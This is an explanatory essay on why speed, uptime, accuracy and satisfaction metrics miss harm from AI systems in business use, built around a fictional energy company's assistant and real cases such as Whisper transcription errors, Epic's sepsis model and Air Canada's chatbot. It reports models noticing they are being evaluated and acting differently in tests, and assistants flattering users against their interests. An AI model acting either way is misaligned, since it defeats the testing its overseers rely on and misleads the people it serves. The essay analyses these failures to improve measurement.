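# Measuring the safety of AI systems in business use: why software performance metrics are not enough

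## What changes when AI takes over a business function

Measuring the safety of an AI system in business use means counting the harmful events, dangerous conditions and failed safeguards that occur while the system does real work, and reporting them alongside the total number of cases. Companies already measure their software closely, but mostly to learn whether it is fast, whether it is running, what it costs and whether customers like it. As AI systems take over work that staff or conventional programs used to do, such as answering customers or drafting letters, companies tend to keep using the same measures.

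### What the usual metrics measure

Service metrics measure a system's speed, availability, technical errors and cost. Latency is the time between a request and the response. Engineers usually report it as a percentile, so a 95th-percentile latency of two seconds means that 95 requests in 100 got a response within two seconds. Availability is the share of time during which people can use a service, so 99.9 per cent availability over a 30-day month allows about 43 minutes of downtime. The error rate counts requests that end in a technical fault, such as a timeout. A service target sets a level for one of these metrics, often in a contract. Two other common figures relate more directly to the content of the work. Task accuracy is the share of cases with a known right answer that the system gets right, and a satisfaction score is the average of users' ratings.

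These measures suited ordinary business software because it followed rules set by a programmer. A billing program applied a tariff to a meter reading the same way every time. If it multiplied wrongly, anyone could repeat the calculation and find the faulty line, and a test that passed once kept passing unless somebody changed something. Many faults were also obvious, such as a page that would not load or a payment that bounced. People still made the judgements. The program showed a balance, and an adviser decided what to tell a customer who could not pay it. That left availability and speed as the main day-to-day concerns.

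The tools for monitoring such software are mature. DevOps, the practice of automating tests and checks throughout a program's life, came into general use in about 2008, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report says these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. It divides AI monitoring into six categories, and only one of them is about keeping a service running consistently.

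### An energy company and its assistant

A fictional company sells gas and electricity to households, and its customers use an AI assistant built on another firm's model. The firm that provides the model is the supplier. The energy company is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. The assistant is in production, which means that it is past testing and real customers are using it.

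The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month, 8,000 of them (4 per cent) with customers who depend on powered medical equipment, such as a home ventilator. It can issue refunds and change payment plans, which makes it an agent, a system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. It also drafts 10,000 replies to complaints each month, which staff approve before they go out.

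The supplier trained a model on a very large body of text, and the assistant learned how to answer from that training. The energy company then added instructions in plain English, which influence the assistant's answers but don't fully determine them. No line of code sets how it responds when a customer mentions a ventilator, and there is no full specification to check the response against.

The same question can also get different answers. A language model normally builds its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, and Rao and colleagues note that behaviour on an identical input may vary slightly or a great deal. The company therefore learns little from asking a question once. Suppose the assistant answers a question wrongly in one run out of 50. A tester who asks it once has a 98 per cent chance of missing the error, and a tester who asks ten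 times still has a chance of about 82 per cent (0.98 to the tenth power). If customers ask that question 1,000 times a month, about 20 of the answers will be wrong.

A tester cannot list in advance everything customers will ask an AI system. A web form takes a date, an account number and a choice from a menu, but in a conversation a customer may raise two disputes at once, paste in a letter from a debt collector, or mention halfway through a billing query that her husband's oxygen machine runs on mains electricity.

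When conventional software cannot find a record, it usually returns an error. An AI assistant may instead invent a refund deadline and give it in the same courteous prose as a true one, while the server logs a successful request. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) centres its account of AI safety on plausible errors like this. It is a perspective piece that helps explain how such errors escape notice, but it has no data on how often they happen.

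The energy company's system can change even if the company changes nothing, because the supplier can update the model. Test results describe only the version tested and may not hold for the updated one. There is little direct evidence on how much trouble this causes, but participants in NIST's workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' releases and to check new features against policy before they went live.

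People also come to rely on the system. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. A run of good results raises reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to lower it again. Their curve of this process is illustrative, but they cite experiments in which users accepted wrong recommendations from an AI system. At the energy company, a member of staff who has approved 200 sound drafts may check the next one less carefully. Where the assistant acts on its own, there may be nobody checking. If it wrongly changes a payment plan, the amount the customer owes this month changes before anyone has time to object, as they could to a wrong sentence about the plan.

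None of these problems is entirely new. Online software has always changed while people were using it, and people trusted automation too much long before chatbots. But most offices have never faced all these problems at once, in a job where an adviser used to judge the computer's output before it reached the customer.

### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a given time in a given environment. Harm is damage to a person's health, money, rights, privacy or opportunities, whether or not that person uses the system. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The assistant creates a hazard if it wrongly tells a household with a ventilator that tomorrow's planned power cut will not affect its street. The hazard leads to harm if the power goes off and the backup battery is flat.

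Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety and reliability are different properties and that neither implies the other. She defines a component failure as not performing the function set by the component's requirements. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events that cause unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can therefore meet every requirement and still cause an accident.

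Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals. Engineers expected this noise, and it was not a fault in the legs. The software treated the signals as proof of touchdown, as specified, and shut down the engines, causing the lander to crash. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

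In slides for a conference talk, Leveson makes the same point with the battery fires on the Boeing 787, where the software satisfied its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. One unit controlled the fans and ducts meant to carry smoke overboard. Another shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, when battery voltage fell. The smoke could then escape only through the cabin.

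A system can also be unreliable but safe, though this case is less familiar. A fail-safe device may break often, but its failures leave it in a harmless state. Human operators who depart from procedure are unreliable by definition, but they sometimes prevent an accident when the procedure does not fit the circumstances. At Three Mile Island, as Leveson points out, operators contributed to the accident by following their training. The energy company's assistant would be unreliable but safe if it dropped out several times a week and passed customers to a staffed telephone line. It would miss its availability target badly, but it would harm nobody as long as somebody answered the telephone.

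Improving one of the two properties can even worsen the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and causes more damage.

Reliability can include safety if the safety constraints are written into the requirements. If "do not crash" is one of the lander's requirements, a crash is a reliability failure. Leveson's own definitions invite this reading, because she separates an organisation's mission from the constraints on how it may pursue that mission. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and it must not poison its neighbours while doing so. A plant that makes its chemicals on schedule while leaking toxins counts as reliable only if production is the sole requirement. In practice, someone has to write the constraint down before any metric can register a breach of it, and service metrics measure the mission. For the energy company,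 resolving billing queries is the mission, and not leaving a ventilator without power is a constraint. A safety measure, in the sense used here, measures performance against the constraints, as a defined count or rate of harmful events, hazards or failed safeguards, with a stated denominator.

The gap is wider for the assistant than it was for the lander. Leveson notes that a system cannot fail if nobody has specified or assumed any requirements for it, since any behaviour is then acceptable. The energy company has exact requirements for response time but hardly any for what the assistant may tell a frightened customer at night. A reliability figure for the assistant therefore covers how quickly it responds but not what it tells that customer.

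### The harm that conventional software has done

Conventional software has also caused grave harm, so one could object that AI is hardly the problem. Two cases make this a strong objection.

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's textbook *Safeware*, describes how this happened. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had replaced many of the hardware interlocks of earlier machines with software checks. In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, corrected it, and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading that showed a large underdose. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been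 prescribed 180 rads but received somewhere between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in a small area. He died of complications five months later.

The Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients at Tyler over two years. Across all sites, the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. The manufacturer took this record as proof of safety, and Leveson lists this confusion of reliability with safety among the causes of the accidents. The company's first safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. The chambers that measured the dose saturated under the intense beam and gave low readings, and the only independent check was the patients' reactions. Leveson and Turner (1993) observe in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that coding errors played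 a part in this case, whereas most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements.

Horizon, the second case, was an ordinary business system. Fujitsu supplied it to the British Post Office to keep its branches' accounts, and bugs made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the people who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands more responsible for illusory losses. About 10,000 claimants were eligible for redress when the volume was published.

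In the group litigation that exposed Horizon, the Post Office defended the system with averages. The 2019 judgment, included in the documents of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), records about 6 million transactions a day and 3 million monthly branch accounts, against fewer than 600 claimants. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, used these figures to calculate probabilities, which Dawson quotes in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*. If a bug had occurred 16 times in Horizon's lifetime, the chance that it had affected a given branch in a given month was about 16 in 3 million. Worden estimated that Horizon would need some 50,000 distinct bugs of a similar kind to produce a one-in-ten chance of a £1,000 loss at a particular claimant's branch in a particular month.

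The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, rejected this on two grounds. First, the claimants were not a random sample of branches, since they had come forward because their accounts had gone wrong. Dawson, a retired mathematician, compares the error to acquitting a murder suspect because murder is rare. The second ground, which bears more directly on measurement, was that the bugs did not affect all branches equally. One, which went undiscovered for five years, affected branches that ran an outreach service in another place. Another occurred only when the same user was logged in at two terminals. A third doubled the value of a reversed transaction, so the loss depended on the size of the sum. An average over the whole network does not describe what happened to people in those situations. Similarly, if an assistant mishandled messages about medical equipment, the harm would be confined to 4 per cent of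 the energy company's conversations.

Fraser also did not accept the Post Office's later corrections to branch accounts as evidence that the software was robust. He reasoned that even if a complaints department fixes every error that reaches it, its efficiency does not show how many errors the system makes. Fujitsu was by then processing more than 10,000 transactions a week by hand because records did not match, which he thought incompatible with a robust system. The Post Office had at first declined to supply the figure.

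Better figures alone might not have protected anyone, because measurement helps only if the organisation is willing to act on it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false data, and that people at the Post Office knew or should have known, while the organisation maintained that the data was always accurate. In July 2016 the chief executive asked for a report on one set of allegations, but a colleague called off the review the same day.

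The objection is right that software could ruin people before it was intelligent, and that the discipline for dealing with such harm is decades old. But industries such as aviation and medical devices adopted safety engineering after people died, and under regulators' supervision. Help desks, billing offices and complaints teams mostly never had to, and Horizon shows that this was due more to custom and regulation than to low stakes. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that makers and deployers of AI still face few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. AI increases the number of these offices running systems whose errors nobody has specified and few people will notice.

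### Why testing before release is not enough

Even with conventional software, companies could never fully establish before launch that a system was safe. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert in the Horizon trial, told the court that every system goes live with unknown bugs, some of which surface only years later. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson explains that engineers could exhaustively test the simpler electromechanical systems of the past, but cannot do this once a system contains much software.

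Rao and colleagues describe the difficulties AI adds to measuring safety. Tests run in controlled settings and can't cover the full variety of exchanges in real use. Outputs vary from run to run. The usual benchmarks measure the model by itself, but in use it works with databases, tools and staff. Conditions also change after release. At the energy company, a price rise or the first cold week of winter brings in customers who have never missed a payment before, with questions that were rare in the summer's tests. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

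The report draws on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. It catalogues what practitioners find hard but does not measure how much testers miss, so the energy company cannot use it to estimate what share of its assistant's errors would get past a good test programme. Its case for measuring in production is still strong, because most of the argument follows from how the systems work. Tests run in June cannot cover conversations that take place in December, or a version of the model that the supplier has not yet released.

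Rao and colleagues call the tests valuable and want them used alongside repeated measurement after release. A wrong answer in a test hurts nobody, and a tester can ask the same question about a ventilator a thousand times without waiting for customers to ask it. The tester also knows the right answer. In production the right answer is often unknown, and the research that Rao and colleagues review describes correct labels for live cases as late, expensive or unobtainable. The energy company's servers can count all 200,000 conversations and time each one to the millisecond, but to find out which of them gave a customer dangerous advice, somebody has to establish what the right advice would have been.

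## What performance and reliability figures leave out

### What teams measure now

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study of how companies build and judge their AI agents. Their main results draw on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot with real users. Every survey question was optional, so most questions had fewer than 86 answers, and some had far fewer.

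Of the 66 respondents who gave their reasons for building an agent, 80 per cent named higher productivity and 72 per cent named fewer hours of human work. Only 12 per cent, or about eight people, named reducing risk. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to productivity being easier to measure. A team can show a productivity gain by timing a task with and without the agent, but it may need months to show that a risk has fallen. These answers are about motives, and a company that built an agent to save time may still watch closely for harm.

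The answers about testing are more direct evidence. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of live use, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Among the 31 survey respondents who described how they check outputs, 74 per cent used people, so those checks depend on how often the people make mistakes. About half used a judge model, an AI model that labels another system's outputs, and 42 per cent used fixed rules.

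Another 29 respondents ranked their difficulties. Of these, 38 per cent put technical performance (correct behaviour as well as speed and scale) first, while one person (3 per cent) chose transparency and governance.

Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents. People could accept an interview only if company policy allowed it, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The bias could run either way, since people who attend a summit on AI agents probably know more about evaluation than staff in an average billing department, but a bank with strict controls may be less willing to discuss them. The survey is good evidence that capable teams put agents into production without a benchmark set,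 but it doesn't reliably measure how many companies do so.

Speed mattered less than one would expect from the usual dashboards. Of 53 respondents, 66 per cent could accept a response time of minutes or longer, because the agent was still much faster than a person doing the same job. These teams care about whether the output is right, which is usually measured by accuracy.

### Errors of different sizes

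Every error has the same weight in an accuracy figure, however much it costs the customer. Suppose the energy company tries two assistants on its 200,000 monthly conversations and both get 97 per cent of them right, so each makes 6,000 errors. Each of the first assistant's errors costs a customer £5, which comes to £30,000 for the month. The second makes 5,940 errors of the same kind, but in the other 60 cases it gives wrong advice about a debt and the customer loses £2,000. Its errors cost £149,700, nearly five times as much, and the 60 debt errors, 1 per cent of the total, account for £120,000 of that, or about 80 per cent.

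Removing all 60 expensive errors would raise accuracy from 97 to 97.03 per cent, which nobody would notice. Accuracy can even improve as the harm grows. An update that removed 2,000 of the £5 errors and added 40 of the £2,000 errors would raise the second assistant's accuracy to almost 98 per cent, so a team that judged the update by accuracy would release it, even though the monthly cost would rise to £219,700.

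The standard measure of speech recognition accuracy is word error rate, which is the number of words a system substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Ten misheard words in a 1,000-word transcript add one percentage point, and so does an invented ten-word sentence. A reader can usually work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but has no way of knowing that nobody spoke the invented sentence.

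In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented text in transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. They cut recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each. They ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Because invented text tended to differ between runs, they checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had said.

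Researchers testing the speech-to-text system Whisper confirmed that it had invented phrases or sentences in 187 audio segments, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Each segment was transcribed twice, and some contained inventions both times, which gave 312 faulty transcripts. Of these, 38 per cent contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim of authority. When one speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". The true rate was probably higher, because the method could not detect an invention that was identical in both runs. The rest of the text in these transcripts was often highly accurate.

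Those results describe a system from 2023, but the problem has persisted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. Word error rate is undefined for these recordings because its formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

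The problem is no longer confined to one supplier. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms. But *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three other speech systems, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, wrote text for 25 to 29 per cent of the files in a noise-only test. The researchers assembled that test themselves to evaluate their own model, which scored 4.5 per cent. These rates are not comparable with the 1.4 per cent, because pure noise is a much harder input than an interview.

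Hospitals now use such systems to write up consultations. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 Associated Press reporting that Nabla, a transcription tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million medical visits for over 30,000 clinicians. These figures indicate how many patients invented sentences could affect, but not how many notes contained one. The rate from the aphasia interviews cannot be applied here because both the recordings and the product were different. To find out, a hospital would have to compare a sample of its own notes with the audio and count invented drugs and diagnoses separately from misspelt words.

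### Who gets the errors

Errors can also fall disproportionately on a small group. The energy company's overall accuracy of 97 per cent could combine 85 per cent accuracy in the 8,000 conversations with customers who depend on medical equipment and 97.5 per cent in the other 192,000. The medically dependent customers would then get 1,200 of the 6,000 wrong answers, or 20 per cent, although they account for only 4 per cent of the conversations. They would get wrong answers at six times the rate of other customers.

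Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = 0.04 × accuracy for medically dependent customers + 0.96 × accuracy for everyone else

If accuracy for the medically dependent group falls by ten points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. The assistant could give a wrong answer in all 8,000 of the group's conversations and the company would still report 93.6 per cent accuracy. The smaller the group, the less its results affect the average, however much is at stake for its members.

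A tool for predicting sepsis in hospitals has shown how unevenly a model can perform. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a medical-records software company, released a model that gives each patient a risk score, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

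Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Results varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests. At the bottom of that range the model was slightly worse than chance, and a hospital with that result would have learned nothing useful from the average across all the tests.

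Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and it is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original in the same systems, after each system had tuned the new model on its own past patients. But to catch 60 per cent of the cases analysed, one health system would have had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could therefore miss many patients or raise far too many alerts.

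The usual breakdown by age, sex, race and ethnicity would not have revealed these differences. The researchers found no major gaps between those groups beyond what their different rates of sepsis would explain. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse in specialist hospitals with more complicated cases. For the energy company, the group that matters could be customers with prepayment meters, or those who write in short fragments, and the company may have to search for it.

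A company that chooses a supplier by its overall average can also pick the product that works worst for the customers who most need it. Mei and colleagues compared transcripts that six speech-to-text services produced in October 2023. The average word error rate was 7 per cent for people without aphasia, 13 per cent for those with fluent aphasia and 21 per cent for those with non-fluent aphasia. Whisper came third of the six for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe, though only 12 speakers had the most severe type. The services have changed since then, so the ranking is out of date.

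### Measuring a stand-in

Often a company can't measure what it cares about, so it measures something related instead. An accuracy figure then describes how well the system predicts that substitute.

The best-known example is an American health-care algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra support. It was meant to find those with the greatest medical need, but its developers trained it to predict each patient's future health costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, compared its scores with patients' illnesses and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower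 scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy against that target would not have revealed the problem.

The sepsis model had a similar weakness. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers criticizes in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* as an imprecise record of whether and when a patient became septic, though he does not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a high score after that point can be correct without giving the doctor any new information. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested for this by counting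 only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the old version's performance declined more.

A ward needs alerts that come early enough to act on and not too many false ones, which even a good AUC measures only indirectly. At the University of Michigan, the new version had an AUC of 0.82 when the 2026 study counted each patient's stay once. But the model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, and only about 2 per cent of the scores above the alert level were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have had to check 69 alerts to find one such case. A nurse who has checked 68 false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alert, an effect the AUC does not measure.

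People sometimes disagree about what the right answer is. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several possible transcripts of the same halting sentence. All six preferred the version without fillers, fragments and repetitions, because it was closest to what they had meant to say. But a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery may want every stutter left in. The choice affected which product scored better. Whisper scored better than Amazon's service when the researchers cleaned the text lightly, but worse when they cleaned it thoroughly.

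The energy company is likely to use its own stand-in. Many help desks count a query as resolved if the customer does not get in touch again within, say, seven days. Customers who gave up or believed a false answer meet that test, as do those who got a correct one. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that tomorrow's power cut will miss her street, she has no reason to call back until the power goes off. Measuring an agent's productivity by the time it takes to finish a task has the same defect, because a wrong refund takes no longer to issue than a right one.

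### Wrong answers that count as successes

A technical error rate does not measure whether answers are true, because the server logs a false reply as a successful request if it arrives in time and in the right format.

An answer of this kind from Air Canada's chatbot led to a legal ruling. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel and refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and that the reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal answered that a customer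 had no reason to think one part of the airline's website more reliable than another.

The reply was prompt, grammatical and relevant, so an ordinary technical log would have shown no fault. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It concerns one chatbot exchange from 2022 and is not evidence of how often today's systems make such mistakes. The case matters for measurement because the customer suffered a definite loss while the system was, technically, working normally.

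Invented answers can improve the technical figures. Suppose 1,000 customers a month ask about an account that the assistant cannot find. If it returns an error each time, the error rate rises by half a percentage point (1,000 out of 200,000) and an engineer investigates. If it makes up a plausible balance, the error rate stays low. Whisper's invented text for silent recordings can hide a fault in the same way, since a blank transcript might have prompted somebody to check the microphone.

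When an agent writes code, the team can check it quickly by compiling it and running tests. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no such quick check. One team, whose agent helps with insurance approvals, learns of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. The energy company can compare any balance or tariff the assistant quotes with the billing database, but it has no such record for checking advice about a ventilator.

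### Drift and supplier updates

An accuracy figure also describes only the period of measurement. Drift is the change in a system's performance as its inputs, or the right answers, change. If the energy company's prices rise on 1 April, an assistant that still quotes March's tariff starts giving wrong answers even though the assistant itself hasn't changed. The questions can change too, as they do in the first cold week of winter. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as an unsolved problem in monitoring AI systems.

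A change in who is asking can hide a decline. Suppose medically dependent customers account for 8 per cent of conversations in January, when power cuts are common, and 2 per cent in July:

| | Share of conversations that are medically dependent | Accuracy for medically dependent customers | Accuracy for everyone else | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8% | 85% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
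| July | 2% | 83% | 97.4% | 97.1% |

Both groups get worse service in July than in January, yet overall accuracy rises by 0.6 points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Reporting the groups separately removes it, if the company has chosen the right groups.

Using a system can also change the data used to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model arrived, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Ideally they would have run both versions silently and compared them, but the hospitals could not switch off alerts they depended on for patient care.

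Suppliers' updates cause more abrupt changes. In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues ran their 187 problem segments through Whisper again, and only 12 (6 per cent) still produced invented text. In the spring, 83 per cent of the transcripts from these segments (312 out of 374) had contained it. They attribute the improvement to updates that OpenAI had probably made in late November. Some of the improvement was likely due to chance, since they had chosen segments that had gone wrong before, but chance alone could hardly explain so large a drop. By December, the spring figures were no longer a fair description of the product. A customer who had changed nothing would have received quite different transcripts, and the next update could just as easily make them worse.

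Newer models are not always better for a particular job. Pan and colleagues report that a new model can break an agent if the team has tuned its instructions and tests to the old model, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. Companies can also wait too long to update. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its improved sepsis model, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original.

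An accuracy figure therefore needs a date and a model version beside it. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so customers can at least choose when the change happens. The company can also keep a few hundred questions with agreed answers, including many about medical equipment, and ask the assistant all of them every week and after every known update. It should decide beforehand how large a change in the results will raise an alarm. A company without a benchmark set, like 15 of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews, has no fixed questions to repeat and may first hear of an update from its customers.

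### What these metrics do catch

Service metrics are cheap and quick to collect, and they cover every conversation without anyone having to read one. They can show within minutes that the assistant is down, that replies have slowed, or that it can no longer reach the billing database. A sudden shift in response time or cost per conversation may also be the first sign that the supplier has changed the model. Overall accuracy reliably detects broad failures. If an update made answers worse for all users and accuracy fell from 97 to 80 per cent, even a modest sample would show it.

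These figures are enough for some systems. Each error by the first of the two assistants above costs £5, so if its errors are also spread evenly, accuracy alone gives a fair idea of the harm. The same may be true of a tool that sorts incoming invoices into folders, provided that staff soon notice a misplaced invoice and can easily move it. The company should still check that the errors are small and evenly spread before it relies on accuracy, and check again when the tool's use changes.

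An outage is a safety matter when people depend on the service and have no other way to get what they need in time. If the energy company's customers can call a staffed telephone line, an outage only annoys them. If the company closed that line at night, the assistant would then be the only way to ask for an emergency battery. At 99.9 per cent availability, it can be down for 43 minutes a month. If demand were spread evenly, about eight of the month's 8,000 conversations with medically dependent customers would fall in that time. But a storm that cuts off a district brings a rush of messages and may overload the assistant, so the downtime is most likely to come when the most people need help.

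A system can also be running but unable to give reliable results. The updated sepsis model can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available. At the University of Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases developed within that hour and without those results, and the researchers excluded these cases from their calculations, as Epic advised. An alert level that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 per cent of all cases. Uptime figures would still include that hour as time the system was running.

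The energy company's own figures have a similar omission. The company calculates the assistant's accuracy from 200,000 conversations, which exclude customers who cannot reach the assistant during a storm. To count them, it would have to check failed connections and abandoned calls against its list of households that have medical equipment.

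## What user satisfaction scores leave out

Satisfaction scores can miss harm even though they come from customers instead of servers. When a chat ends, the energy company asks the customer to rate the assistant from 1 to 5, and a manager watches the monthly average. A customer who gives a 5 may not know that the answer was wrong, or she may like the behaviour that does the damage. The damage may also fall on someone whom the company doesn't ask for a rating, such as a person the customer is about to harm.

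### Errors the customer cannot see

Most people ask an AI assistant a question because they don't know the answer. They can tell whether the reply was quick, polite and clear, but usually not whether it was true. A customer wrongly told that tomorrow's power cut won't affect her street is likely to leave a good rating. Jake Moffatt might well have given Air Canada's chatbot a good rating too, before the airline refused him the refund the chatbot had said he could claim.

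The company could send its survey a week later, when customers have discovered some of the errors, such as the wrong answer about the power cut. The survey would still miss wrong advice that keeps a customer on a needlessly expensive tariff, because nothing happens to make her suspicious.

### Agreement that users enjoy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to sycophancy in experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

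In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose four disputes in which the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version that agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's conduct as either reasonable or unreasonable. Participants in both experiments then rated the quality of the replies and their own willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

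Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher for quality in both experiments. Their willingness to repair the conflict was 28 per cent lower in the imagined disputes and 10 per cent lower in the real ones. These percentages compare average scores on a seven-point scale, not numbers of people, so the 10 per cent drop is about half a point. Participants who got sycophantic replies also rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use the system again.

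Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first reported these two experiments in a preprint with the same title. The published version keeps the figures and adds a third experiment, in which 801 people read similar replies and the researchers told some of them that a human had written the replies. Willingness to repair fell by 21 per cent, and the range for quality became 9 to 15 per cent. Telling people that a human had written the replies did not significantly change the effect on repair, so a label saying "you are talking to an AI" may offer little protection.

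None of the three experiments included a neutral reply because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies for approval. The experiments instead compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that told the user off, so some of the difference in ratings may be a dislike of criticism. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The 28 per cent figure is better evidence of bad advice, because outsiders had agreed on who was at fault, but those participants were only imagining the dispute. All the answers concern what people intended to do just after one exchange.

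The behaviour was common in ordinary products. When the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, and suppliers have since replaced most of the models.

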